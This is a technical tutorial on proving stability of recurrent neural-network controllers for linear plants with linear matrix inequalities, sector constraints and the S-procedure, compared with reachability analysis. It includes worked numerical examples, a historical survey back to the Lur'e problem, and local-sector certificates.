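# Stability certificates from linear matrix inequalities for recurrent neural-network controllers, compared with reachability guarantees

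## Control loops, stability and reachable sets

A stability certificate for a neural-network controller is a mathematical proof that the machine it controls will settle at the intended resting point. Control engineers have long had such proofs for linear controllers. Neural networks are harder to certify because they contain many nonlinear activation functions, and for a recurrent network the proof must also cover the contents of its memory. Reachability analysis provides a different guarantee by computing a set that contains every state the machine could occupy over a stated number of time steps.

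### Plant, controller and memory

The physical system under control is the plant. For a robotic control system, Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, give the robot itself as the plant. The controller is the algorithm that turns measurements of the plant into commands. Each feeds the other, and the two together form a closed loop. A digital controller acts at regular ticks, so the natural description is a discrete-time model, which gives the plant's next state from its present state and the present command:

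x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

Here k counts time steps, x lists the numbers that describe the plant (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity), and u is the command, such as a motor torque. If the controller computes u from x by a fixed rule π, substituting π(x) for u gives a single map, x(k+1) = g(x(k)), so we can study the loop by studying what happens when g is applied repeatedly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use this formulation in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* for α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on functions containing neural networks.

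A network can fit its training data closely and still fail in a control loop, because each error alters the next measurement. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent controllers on six tasks, including balancing a pendulum, steering a vehicle and regulating the frequency of a power grid. Controllers trained with ordinary policy gradients, which adjust the weights towards higher reward, failed to bring the system back to rest from some starting states in every task except the vehicle one, where the plant is stable without a controller. Simulation can expose such failures, but it provides no formal guarantee, as Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) point out in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*.

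Most real controllers receive only part of x. In the linear plants that Gu and colleagues study, the sensors deliver the measurement

y(k) = C_G x(k)

and the command moves the plant to its next state by the rule

x(k+1) = A_G x(k) + B_G u(k)

where A_G, B_G and C_G are fixed matrices. Suppose that the only sensor on a pendulum reads its angle. A pendulum that swings through the vertical to the left gives the same reading as one that swings through it to the right, yet the two need opposite pushes. No rule that maps the present reading to a command can tell them apart, whereas two successive readings reveal the velocity. The controller therefore has to store something about the past. A plain recurrent network stores it in a hidden state ξ:

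ξ(k+1) = tanh(W ξ(k) + U y(k)), u(k) = K ξ(k)

The weight matrices W, U and K come from training, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Gu and colleagues allow a somewhat wider class of controllers, with linear paths that bypass the activation, and set the initial memory to ξ(0) = 0. The loop's next step depends on both x and ξ, so the analysis uses the joint state ζ, which stacks them in one vector. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same plant, controller and joint state.

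### What it means for the loop to settle

An equilibrium is a joint state that the loop does not leave. For a network without memory, Yin and colleagues require that the plant state stay constant under the command u\* and that the network output u\* at that state. The recurrent network above has no bias terms, and tanh(0) = 0, so ζ = 0 is an equilibrium. A network with biases may have a different equilibrium, and one then measures distances from that point.

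Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, collect the standard definitions. An equilibrium at zero is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a start within δ of zero keeps the state within ε for ever. It is asymptotically stable if, besides this, every start close enough to zero leads to zero in the limit. Exponential stability adds a speed:

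‖ζ(k)‖ ≤ c ρᵏ ‖ζ(0)‖, with ρ < 1

With ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side halves about every seven steps. If c = 10, the bound allows the distance to grow nearly tenfold early on and drops below the initial distance only at step 22, so it may not rule out a collision with a nearby wall.

Stability is global when the loop converges from every starting state, which is often impossible. For example, the one-dimensional plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, is not globally stable under the controller u = −tanh(x). Without control, the state grows by 20% a step. The command never exceeds 1 in size, so it exceeds this growth only while |x| is below about 5. From x = 4, the next state is 3.80 and the loop converges to zero; from x = 6, the next state is 6.20 and the loop diverges. The region of attraction, also called the basin of attraction, is the set of starting states from which the loop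 converges to the equilibrium, here the interval from about −5 to 5. In higher dimensions its exact shape is rarely simple, and Yin and colleagues look for an ellipsoid that fits inside it.

The interval from −4 to 4 in the same example is a forward invariant set, meaning that no trajectory leaves it once inside. Invariance does not imply convergence, since a loop can cycle inside the set forever, but it does guarantee safety if the set contains no dangerous state. Song and colleagues have in mind an authority that must decide whether to approve a vendor's finished controller. With a forward invariant set free of dangerous states, the authority could establish that the controller is safe from every starting state in the set.

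Linearization gives a stability test that needs little computation. Near an equilibrium, a smooth loop behaves almost like a linear one, ζ⁺ = Aζ, which converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value. If they are, the equilibrium of the nonlinear loop is also asymptotically stable. (Bof and colleagues print the limit in this theorem as 0, a misprint for the 1 that their proof uses.) But the test doesn't give the size of the region in which the nonlinear loop converges, and a region of unknown size is of little use to an operator.

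### Two other things called stability

Papers on recurrent networks often use "stable" to describe the network alone, without a plant. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) gives a sufficient condition for the stability of a plain recurrent network: the norm of its recurrent weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, must be below 1/L, where L is the steepest slope of the activation function. For tanh this means ‖W‖ < 1. A closely related property is contraction, under which two copies of the network that receive the same input converge to each other whatever their starting hidden states. A network can be bounded without being contracting. According to *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations always stays within bounds but can behave chaotically inside them.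 *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) reviews literature that uses other variants, such as input-to-state stability, which limits how far bounded inputs can drive the state.

A proof that the network is stable on its own does not show that the loop is stable, and a loop can be stable even when its controller alone is not. For example, the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u comes to rest by itself, and the network ξ⁺ = tanh(0.5ξ + x) with output u = ξ comfortably meets the stability condition, with ‖W‖ = 0.5. Yet when the two are connected, the joint state grows by about 50% a step near zero, and a small positive disturbance carries x to a new resting point near 2. Conversely, the linear controller ξ⁺ = 1.1ξ + 0.3x, u = −0.3ξ is unstable on its own, since its state grows by 10% a step when the input is zero. In a loop with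 the same plant, both eigenvalues of the joint system equal 0.8, so the joint state converges to zero from any starting point.

The word "stable" also describes a network whose output barely changes when its input changes a little. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) notes that much of the formal work on neural networks concerns networks in isolation, such as image classifiers, and often aims to defend against adversarial examples, which are small input changes that flip the answer. Insensitivity to small input changes is a property of a single evaluation of the network, and it does not guarantee that the closed loop is stable. A controller that always outputs zero is completely insensitive to its input, but an unstable plant still diverges under it.

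### Lyapunov functions and linear matrix inequalities

A Lyapunov function V can prove convergence without following each of the infinitely many trajectories. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step away from it. Song and colleagues describe it as a pseudo potential energy. For the loop x⁺ = 0.5x, V(x) = x² is such a function, because after one step it equals 0.25x², a quarter of its previous value. Starting from x = 8, the states are 8, 4, 2, 1 and the values of V are 64, 16, 4, 1. V shrinks by the same factor from every nonzero starting state and at all future steps. Since V never increases, the set where V ≤ c is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts there never leaves.

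With several state variables the plain squared length may fail as a Lyapunov function even though the loop converges. Consider

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the loop is stable. But the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), and its length doubles. The remedy is to weight the variables. With V = x₁² + 16x₂², the same step takes V from 16 to 8, and one can check that V falls from every nonzero state. The general form of such a function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix, here with 1 and 16 on its diagonal. P has to be positive definite, meaning that xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero x. For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax, the change in V over one step is xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x, so the proof consists of a P with

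P ≻ 0 and AᵀPA − P ≺ 0

where ≻ 0 reads "is positive definite" and ≺ 0 "is negative definite".

Once A is known, every entry of these matrices depends linearly on the unknown entries of P, so the pair of conditions is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). In the example, if P has 1 and p on its diagonal, the condition reduces to p > 64/9, about 7.1. The solutions of an LMI always form a convex set, so the average of two valid matrices P is also valid. A solver can therefore search for a solution without getting stuck in local minima that are not global. The problem of minimising a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs is called a semidefinite program.

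P also gives the constants in the exponential bound. If V shrinks by at least the factor ρ² at each step, the bound holds with rate ρ, and c is the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. Choosing p = 16 gives c = 4 and ρ ≈ 0.81. A larger p brings ρ closer to its true value of 0.5 but increases c, so two correct certificates for the same loop can have quite different constants.

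Bof and colleagues prove that a suitable P exists for a linear loop exactly when the loop is stable. When the loop contains a neural network, the standard method replaces each activation function with a quadratic inequality that its inputs and outputs always satisfy, then searches for a P that works for everything consistent with those inequalities. Finding such a P still proves stability, but the search can fail even for a stable loop, because the inequalities may allow behaviour that the real network never shows. This gap between what is true and what the method can prove is called conservatism.

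Methods other than LMIs can also check that V decreases. Li and colleagues bound the change in V over a box of states and split the box into smaller pieces wherever the bound is inconclusive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this type that uses a neural-network model of a 2D quadrotor. The tools must certify stability on randomly drawn rings between two levels of V.

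### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step k contains every state the loop can be in after k steps if it starts in a given set X₀. Everett and colleagues define it recursively, with X₀ as the set at step 0 and each later set as the image of the previous one under the closed-loop map. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x and X₀ is the interval from −8 to 8, the set at step 1 is the interval from −4 to 4, and the set at step 2 is the interval from −2 to 2.

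Computing the exact reachable sets is intractable for a loop with a neural network in it, so practical methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set such as a box that is guaranteed to contain the true one. If none of the boxes up to step N touches an obstacle, and the last box lies inside the goal, then the real loop avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal at step N. If a box touches the obstacle, the real loop may or may not hit it.

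Looseness can also build up from step to step. Suppose a loop rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step, and the analysis encloses each result in an axis-aligned box before computing the next. Enclosing the rotated box in a new one increases the width by a factor of about 1.41, which more than cancels the shrinkage. After ten steps, the true set has shrunk to about 35% of its original size, but the box has grown to about 11 times its original size.

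For a recurrent controller, these sets must cover ζ, not just x, because the controller's memory affects its next command. Everett and colleagues consider a controller without memory, whose command depends only on the current measurement.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) lists the main ways to analyse control loops that contain neural networks: over-approximating reachable sets, using mixed-integer programs to compare the network with an existing robust controller, and using quadratic constraints to derive a stability certificate. Only some of this work covers controllers with memory, such as recurrent ones. Gu and colleagues estimate that the number of unknowns in their semidefinite program grows with the square of the combined number of hidden states and activations, and that the usual solvers take time proportional to the cube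 of the number of unknowns. On that estimate, doubling the controller's size multiplies the computing time by about 64.

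## From a recurrent controller to a stability certificate, step by step

When a recurrent controller steers a linear plant, only the activation functions make the loop nonlinear. The rest of the loop consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the first step towards a certificate is to separate the activation functions from it.

The following loop is small enough to work through by hand:

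x⁺ = 1.2x + u, u = −0.9x + 0.2ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.4ξ)

The plant is unstable without control. The controller measures x and has one hidden unit, ξ. Its command combines a linear reaction to the measurement with a contribution from memory. (The term −0.9x is there because a global proof of this kind needs a loop that is stable even when the tanh outputs zero, as La Bella and colleagues show.)

### Separating the activation functions

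Let v be the vector of inputs to all the activation functions in the loop, and w the vector of their outputs. The loop then takes the standard form

ζ⁺ = Aζ + Bw, v = Cζ, w = φ(v)

where φ applies each activation function to its own entry of v. In the example, substituting the command into the plant gives x⁺ = 0.3x + 0.2ξ. The hidden state's next value is simply w, and v = 0.5x + 0.4ξ. So A has rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0, 0), B is the column (0, 1), and C is the row (0.5, 0.4).

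The same substitution works at any size. Take the linear plant with matrices A_G, B_G and C_G and the plain recurrent network with weights W, U and K, and add a direct path F from measurement to command, so that u = Kξ + Fy. Then

- A has the block rows (A_G + B_G F C_G, B_G K) and (0, 0)
- B stacks a zero block on an identity matrix
- C is the block row (U C_G, W)

In the example, A_G = 1.2, B_G = C_G = 1 and F = −0.9. Gu and colleagues allow a wider class of controllers, in which the hidden state also has its own linear dynamics and activation outputs can enter the command directly. This changes the entries of A and B but not the form.

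A controller with several layers needs one more term. Within a single time step, the outputs of the first layer are inputs to the second, so v depends on w as well as on ζ:

v = Cζ + Dw

For an ordinary stack of layers, D has non-zero blocks only below its diagonal, because each layer feeds only the next one. Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022), in *Dynamic state feedback controller and observer design for dynamic artificial neural network models*, point out that much of the control literature sets D = 0 to simplify proofs, which rules out networks with more than one hidden layer. If D contains loops, v and w depend on each other within the same step, and one must first check that the equations have a solution. A stack of layers always has a solution, because one can compute the layers in order.

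The standard form does not distinguish between activation functions from the plant model and those from the controller. La Bella and colleagues study the opposite of the arrangement here, a linear controller for a plant modeled by a recurrent network, and get equations of the same type. Gu and colleagues say their method extends to loops where both the plant model and the controller are recurrent networks.

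### Biases and the equilibrium

The example has no biases, but trained networks usually do. Suppose that the hidden unit has a bias of 0.3:

ξ⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.4ξ + 0.3)

Setting x⁺ = x and ξ⁺ = ξ and solving numerically puts the equilibrium at about x\* = 0.15, ξ\* = 0.53. Now measure everything from there. Let ζ̃ = ζ − ζ\*, and define ṽ and w̃ in the same way as differences from the values that v and w have at rest. Subtracting the equilibrium equation from the loop equation cancels the bias, which leaves

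ζ̃⁺ = Aζ̃ + Bw̃, ṽ = Cζ̃, w̃ = φ(v\* + ṽ) − φ(v\*)

A, B and C are the same as before, but the graph of the activation function has moved so that the resting point lies at the origin. The proof can ignore the biases if the moved graph still satisfies the inequality that described the original one. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues show that it does when the slope of the activation function stays within the same limits as the sector. Tanh and ReLU (which outputs v when v is positive and zero otherwise) both have slopes between 0 and 1, so they meet this condition.

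GELU, which multiplies v by the probability that a standard normal variable is below v, can fail this test. Its graph lies between the lines w = 0 and w = v, but its slope reaches about 1.13 near v = 1.4. Around an equilibrium there, the moved graph leaves the sector, so the proof needs a wider sector.

Barabanov and Prokhorov (2002), in *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, presented the treatment of non-zero biases as an advance over earlier stability conditions for recurrent networks. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, also handle non-zero biases, by describing the network through the difference between its outputs for two inputs. One input can then be the equilibrium, and the biases cancel. Their controller has no memory, but the same subtraction works for a recurrent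 controller.

### The sector constraint

The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = v. Put differently, tanh(v) has the same sign as v and is never larger in size. Both facts fit into one quadratic inequality:

w(v − w) ≥ 0

For v = 2, tanh gives w ≈ 0.96, and the left-hand side is about 1. An output of 3 or −1 would make it −3, which violates the inequality. Some outputs that tanh never produces for this input, such as w = 0 or w = 2, also satisfy the inequality. So a proof that uses only this inequality holds for every activation function in the sector, including ReLU and a rough lookup table for tanh that stays between the two lines. Sharper constraints can reduce the conservatism by excluding some of these alternatives.

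The sector depends on the activation function. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues list slopes from 0 to 0.25 for the logistic sigmoid, shifted so that it maps zero to zero, and from a to 1 for leaky ReLU, where a is its small slope. For a sector from 0 to β, the inequality becomes w(βv − w) ≥ 0.

With many activation functions there are many such inequalities, and any weighted sum of them with non-negative weights is also true. In matrix form,

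2wᵀΛ(v − w) ≥ 0

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that holds the weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These are the multipliers. The factor 2 is there only to make the later matrices tidier. Λ has to be diagonal because an off-diagonal entry would multiply the output of one activation function by the gap v − w of another, and the sector does not fix the sign of that product.

### Joining the constraint to the Lyapunov condition

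The aim is to show that V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ shrinks by at least the factor ρ² at every step, that is, V(ζ⁺) − ρ²V(ζ) ≤ 0. This is not yet a condition on a matrix, because ζ⁺ contains w, which depends on ζ through tanh. Treating w as a free variable would give a quadratic expression, but the condition would then be impossible to meet. In the example with P = I, setting ζ = 0 and w = 1 raises V from 0 to 1, which cannot happen in the real loop because tanh(0) = 0.

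The S-procedure brings in that knowledge by adding the constraint to the condition:

V(ζ⁺) − ρ²V(ζ) + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) ≤ 0 for all ζ and all w

If this inequality holds, then for any pair of ζ and w that the loop can produce, the added term is zero or positive, so the rest of the expression must be zero or negative, and V shrinks as required. The added term may be negative for pairs that the loop cannot produce, so V can rise there. For example, at ζ = 0 and w = 1 with λ = 1, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the inequality holds even though V rises.

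The inequality implies the decrease in V, but whether the converse holds depends on the number of constraints. If there is only one quadratic constraint and some pair satisfies it strictly, then a suitable multiplier exists whenever the decrease holds for every pair that satisfies the constraint. This is the S-lemma, which Gu and colleagues take from work Yakubovich published in 1971. With several constraints, the decrease can hold even when no suitable multipliers exist. This step therefore adds no conservatism for one activation function, but it can for a network with hundreds.

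To turn the condition into a matrix, expand V(ζ⁺) = (Aζ + Bw)ᵀP(Aζ + Bw), substitute v = Cζ in the constraint, and collect terms. Everything is now quadratic in the stacked vector (ζ, w), and the condition holds for all ζ and w exactly when

```
| AᵀPA − ρ²P     AᵀPB + CᵀΛ |
| BᵀPA + ΛC      BᵀPB − 2Λ  |   ⪯ 0
```

where ⪯ 0 reads "is negative semidefinite", so that the quadratic expression is never positive. For a controller with several layers, the lower right block gains the term ΛD + DᵀΛ.

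The upper left block is the condition for a linear loop without activation functions, with ρ² in place of 1. The constraint is needed because without Λ the lower right block would be BᵀPB, which is positive whenever the activation outputs affect the state. In the off-diagonal blocks, CᵀΛ accounts for the dependence of the activation outputs on the state.

P and Λ are the unknowns. A, B and C are fixed once training has finished, so for a fixed ρ every entry of the matrix is linear in P and Λ, and the condition is an LMI. If the weights were also unknown, AᵀPA would contain products of unknowns, so choosing the weights and P together takes extra work.

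Since ρ² multiplies P, one cannot treat ρ as another unknown in the solver either. The usual remedy is bisection, which tries a value of ρ between 0 and 1, lowers it if the solver finds a P and raises it if not. Ten trials determine ρ to within about 0.001. One also has to require P ≻ 0, since P = 0 and Λ = 0 satisfy the matrix inequality without proving stability. A valid P and Λ remain valid when multiplied by the same positive number, so one can require P ⪰ I without loss of generality, which keeps the solver away from zero.

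In the cart-pole task of Gu and colleagues, a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The plant has 4 states, and the controller has 16 hidden states and 16 activation functions. P is therefore a 20 × 20 symmetric matrix with 210 independent entries, and Λ adds 16 more, so the analysis of a finished controller has 226 unknowns and a 36 × 36 matrix to test.

### The example in numbers

In the two-state loop, take P = I, so that V = x² + ξ², with λ = 1 and ρ = 1. The change in V over one step is

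(0.3x + 0.2ξ)² + w² − x² − ξ²

and the constraint adds 2w(0.5x + 0.4ξ − w). Collecting the terms gives the matrix with rows

(−0.91, 0.06, 0.5)

(0.06, −0.96, 0.4)

(0.5, 0.4, −1)

For instance, the first entry is 0.3² − 1, and the last is 1 − 2. A symmetric matrix is negative definite exactly when the leading minors of its negative, which are the determinants of the top left 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 corners, are all positive. Here they are 0.91, 0.87 and 0.46, so the certificate holds. It holds from every starting state because the sector contains tanh over the whole line.

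One can also check the result without determinants. Completing the square in w turns the whole expression into

−(w − v)² − 0.66x² + 0.52xξ − 0.80ξ²

The last three terms add up to a negative number unless x and ξ are both zero, because 0.52² is smaller than 4 × 0.66 × 0.80, and this completes the proof that this loop converges.

For example, if the loop starts at x = 4 and ξ = 0, the activation receives v = 2 and outputs w ≈ 0.96, and in one step the loop moves to x = 1.2 and ξ ≈ 0.96. V drops from 16 to 2.37, a change of −13.63. Adding the constraint term, about 2.00, gives −11.63, so V falls by more than the inequality requires.

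With P = I and ρ = 1, any multiplier λ between about 0.58 and 3.67 works, not just λ = 1. Below that range the constraint is too weak to offset the w² in V(ζ⁺), and above it the off-diagonal terms outweigh the diagonal.

The same P and λ also certify a rate. Setting ρ² = 0.6 changes the first two diagonal entries to −0.51 and −0.56. The leading minors of the negated matrix become 0.51, 0.28 and 0.04, which are all still positive, so x² + ξ² falls by at least 40% per step. The small third minor shows that ρ² can't go much lower, and for P = I the limit is ρ² ≈ 0.54. A better description of tanh would not lower this limit, because tanh is almost linear near zero, and from a small initial state with ξ about 0.77 times x, x² + ξ² falls to only 54% of its value in one step.

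A better choice is P = diag(2.5, 1), which gives V = 2.5x² + ξ². With λ = 1, the condition then holds for ρ² = 0.45, or ρ ≈ 0.67. The eigenvalues of the linearized loop are 0.67 and 0.03, so near the origin the distance to it is multiplied by about 0.67 per step in the long run, and no method could certify a smaller ρ. The certificate is therefore almost exact. Such a close match is lucky and the loop is very small. For larger networks, there is usually a gap between the certified rate and the true one.

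### From a falling V to a bound on the distance

If V shrinks by the factor ρ² at every step, then after k steps V(ζ(k)) ≤ ρ²ᵏ V(ζ(0)). The eigenvalues of P turn this into a bound on the distance. Writing p_min and p_max for the smallest and largest,

p_min‖ζ‖² ≤ ζᵀPζ ≤ p_max‖ζ‖²

Applying the left inequality at step k and the right one at step 0 gives

p_min‖ζ(k)‖² ≤ V(ζ(k)) ≤ ρ²ᵏ V(ζ(0)) ≤ ρ²ᵏ p_max‖ζ(0)‖²

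Dividing by p_min and taking square roots yields the exponential bound:

‖ζ(k)‖ ≤ √cond(P) · ρᵏ · ‖ζ(0)‖

where cond(P) = p_max/p_min is the condition number of P. It measures how far the ellipsoids on which V is constant are from being round. For P = I they are round and the constant in front is 1. For P = diag(2.5, 1) it is √2.5 ≈ 1.58.

The table compares the two bounds with the real trajectory from x = 4, ξ = 0.

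| Step | x | ξ | Distance to zero | Bound from P = I, ρ² = 0.6 | Bound from P = diag(2.5, 1), ρ² = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.32 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 3.10 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 2.40 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The second bound is looser than the first initially but tighter from step 4 onward. Both are proved for the same loop, so one can use the smaller bound at each step. Both are loose along this trajectory because tanh saturates in the first step and shrinks the state faster than the worst case in the sector would.

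Gu and colleagues state their bound for the plant state alone, as ‖x(k)‖ ≤ √cond(P) · ρᵏ · ‖x(0)‖. This is valid because their equilibrium is at zero and they start the controller's memory at zero, so that ‖ζ(0)‖ = ‖x(0)‖. With biases, the equilibrium memory ξ\* is generally not zero. In the version of the example with a bias of 0.3, if the plant starts at its equilibrium value of 0.15 but ξ starts at 0, x drops to about 0.05 after one step before returning. The right-hand side must therefore use the initial distance from equilibrium in the joint state, which includes the gap between the initial memory and ξ\*.

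The choice of ρ also determines what the certificate proves. Gu and colleagues set ρ = 0.98 for their cart-pole, vehicle and pendubot (a two-link arm with one motor) tasks. In the vehicle task a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the bound halves about every 0.7 seconds. They set ρ = 1 for the two pendulum tasks. With ρ = 1, the non-strict matrix inequality (⪯) proves that V never rises, which keeps the loop near the equilibrium but does not guarantee that it converges there. If the matrix is strictly negative definite, as in the worked example, some ρ slightly below 1 also satisfies the condition, and convergence follows.

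### The same condition in other notation

Published versions of this LMI often look different, mostly because they are meant for controller design. Nikolakopoulou et al. and La Bella et al. use a matrix with three block rows that contains the inverse of P instead of products such as AᵀPA. They derive it using the Schur complement, which replaces a product with a larger matrix. If Z ≻ 0, then X − YᵀZ⁻¹Y is positive definite exactly when the matrix with block rows (X, Yᵀ) and (Y, Z) is. For a controller whose weights are already fixed, the same loops satisfy both forms of the LMI, apart from the distinction between strict and non-strict inequalities.

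For activation functions in the sector from 0 to 1, Gu and colleagues first replace w with z = 2w − v. The sector constraint then becomes |z| ≤ |v| for each activation function. This constraint is equivalent to the original because v² − z² = 4w(v − w), so the substitution again serves mainly to prepare for training.

Papers also define the constants differently. The multiplier used by Nikolakopoulou and colleagues equals 2Λ in the notation used here. Hashemi and colleagues require V(ζ⁺) ≤ ρV(ζ), without squaring ρ, so a rate of 0.6 in their convention is about 0.77 here. Anyone comparing certificates from two papers should check the conventions before concluding that one loop converges faster.

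### From the Lur'e problem to recurrent controllers

A Lur'e system is a linear system in feedback with a nonlinear element that satisfies a sector bound. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues trace it to a 1944 work by Lur'e and Postnikov. The Lur'e problem is to prove absolute stability, which means stability for every nonlinear element in the sector. In discrete time, a Lur'e system has the same equations as a recurrent network with one hidden layer, so results about one apply to the other.

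Researchers began to use this connection in the 1990s. In *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, Suykens and Vandewalle (1995) represented a multilayer recurrent network as alternating linear and sector-bounded nonlinear maps, which they called an NLq system, and derived sufficient conditions for global stability. In the book chapter *NLq Theory*, Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1996) put a neural model of the plant and a neural controller with memory into one such system, so the idea of certifying the two together dates from this period. In their later article *NLq theory* (1997), they considered how to impose stability on a network as well as how to check it.

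LMIs made such conditions practical to test. In *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, Steil and Ritter (1999) used LMIs to find how far a network's weights could vary during operation while the network remained stable. Barabanov and Prokhorov took the weights as fixed after training and showed that several earlier results were special cases of their approach. They analyzed the network alone, without external input. Their second 2002 paper, *Two alternative stability criteria for discrete-time RMLP*, gives two LMI conditions for multilayer networks that differ in strength and in how much computation they require.

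*Optimization Problems Arising in Stability Analysis of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks* calls the results of absolute stability criteria for recurrent networks "rather weak" and proposes a more powerful method. But that method must maximise non-convex functions over polytopes at every stage, whereas an LMI is a single convex problem.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2007), Anderson, Young and colleagues extended the analysis to a recurrent network that learns while it controls a plant. They replaced the activation functions and the changing weights with integral quadratic constraints, which bound signals summed over time, and found a range of weights within which the loop is guaranteed to be stable. In their slides on the same line of work, *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*,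 the learning agent runs in parallel with a conventionally engineered controller. The worked example has the same arrangement, with −0.9x as the engineered part and 0.2ξ as the learned part. According to Gu and colleagues, this early approach had to confine each weight update to a small box around the previous weights because its conditions were not convex in the weights.

By then many types of recurrent network had their own stability conditions, and two groups set out to unify them. Liu (2009), in *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks based on standard neural network models*, wrote Hopfield networks, cellular networks, recurrent multilayer perceptrons and others in a common form, a linear dynamic system connected to a static nonlinear operator, and used the S-procedure to derive stability conditions for them all. Kim, Patrón and Braatz (2011), in *Standard representation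 and stability analysis of dynamic artificial neural networks*, did the same for three classes of network. The form used here is essentially their "standard nonlinear operator form", which they developed further in a 2018 journal article. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues adopt it, keep the matrix D so that it covers deep networks, and use it to design controllers.

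## Certifying a region when no global certificate exists

For many useful loops, the matrix inequality built on the global sector has no solution. Sometimes the method is too weak to prove global stability, but often the loop diverges from some starting states, so no global certificate can exist. It may still be possible to prove convergence from a bounded set of starting states around the equilibrium.

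### Why the global condition fails

Call a unit that applies one activation function a neuron. In the sector from 0 to 1, a neuron's output may lie anywhere between w = 0 and w = v. At both ends the constraint term 2wᵀΛ(v − w) is zero for every choice of multipliers, so it cannot offset a rise in V. The LMI therefore requires V to fall along two linear loops:

ζ⁺ = Aζ (every neuron off)

ζ⁺ = (A + BC)ζ (every neuron linear)

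La Bella and colleagues prove that a strict solution exists only if the loop with all neurons off and the loop with all neurons linear are stable under the same matrix P. The same reasoning covers mixtures, because each neuron can be off or linear independently of the others. A single layer of 16 neurons therefore requires one P that works for 65,536 linear loops.

Sharing P is restrictive. Suppose the neurons-off loop is x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, and the neurons-linear loop is x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁, x₂⁺ = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂. Each loop is stable on its own, since its eigenvalues are both 0.5. But alternating between them makes some states grow more than fourfold every two steps, so no single Lyapunov function can decrease along both.

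For an unstable plant, the neurons-off loop is usually what rules out a global certificate. With a plain recurrent network and no direct path from measurement to command, the eigenvalues of A are those of the plant matrix A_G, plus some zero eigenvalues. If the plant is unstable, so is A, and the LMI has no solution for any weights. This reflects a real limit of the controller rather than conservatism in the LMI, because the network's output is bounded and no bounded command can bring an unstable linear plant back from far enough away from the equilibrium.

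A plant with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 is a borderline case. The loop x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh(x) converges from every starting state, but far from zero it moves by only 0.5 a step, which is too slow for an exponential bound. The strict LMI has no solution here either. La Bella and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in loops with integral action, where the controller adds up past tracking errors. In those loops, nothing corrects the accumulated sum when the neurons are off.

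Gu and colleagues can avoid the problem because their controllers combine linear dynamics with neurons. The linear part can stabilise the plant by itself, and the neurons then modify its commands, so their theorem for linear plants holds for any initial state x(0). But the theorem assumes a motor that can deliver any torque. Real motors saturate, and saturation is also a function in the sector from 0 to 1, so adding it to the model brings back the neurons-off condition.

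### A local sector in one dimension

The loop

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.9 tanh(x)

shows both the failure and the remedy. With the neuron off, x grows by 20% a step, and with the neuron linear, x⁺ = 0.3x. In the LMI with ρ = 1, the upper left entry is (1.2² − 1)P = 0.44P. The multiplier does not appear in it, so no choice of λ can make it negative.

The loop does converge from a limited range of initial states. Its equilibria satisfy 0.2x = 0.9 tanh(x), so they are at x = 0 and |x| ≈ 4.499. From x = 4 the next state is 3.90, and from x = 5 it is 5.10.

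Suppose now that x stays between −r and r. On that range the ratio tanh(x)/x never drops below its value at the edge, so the graph of tanh lies between the lines with slopes α = tanh(r)/r and 1. This is a local sector. In general form, with lower slope α and upper slope β, the constraint reads

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0 for v in the stated range

The weakest neuron response that the proof now has to consider is w = αv, so w can be zero only when v = 0. Each step therefore multiplies the state by a number between 0.3 and 1.2 − 0.9α.

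| Range r | Lower slope α | Largest factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.901 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.975 |
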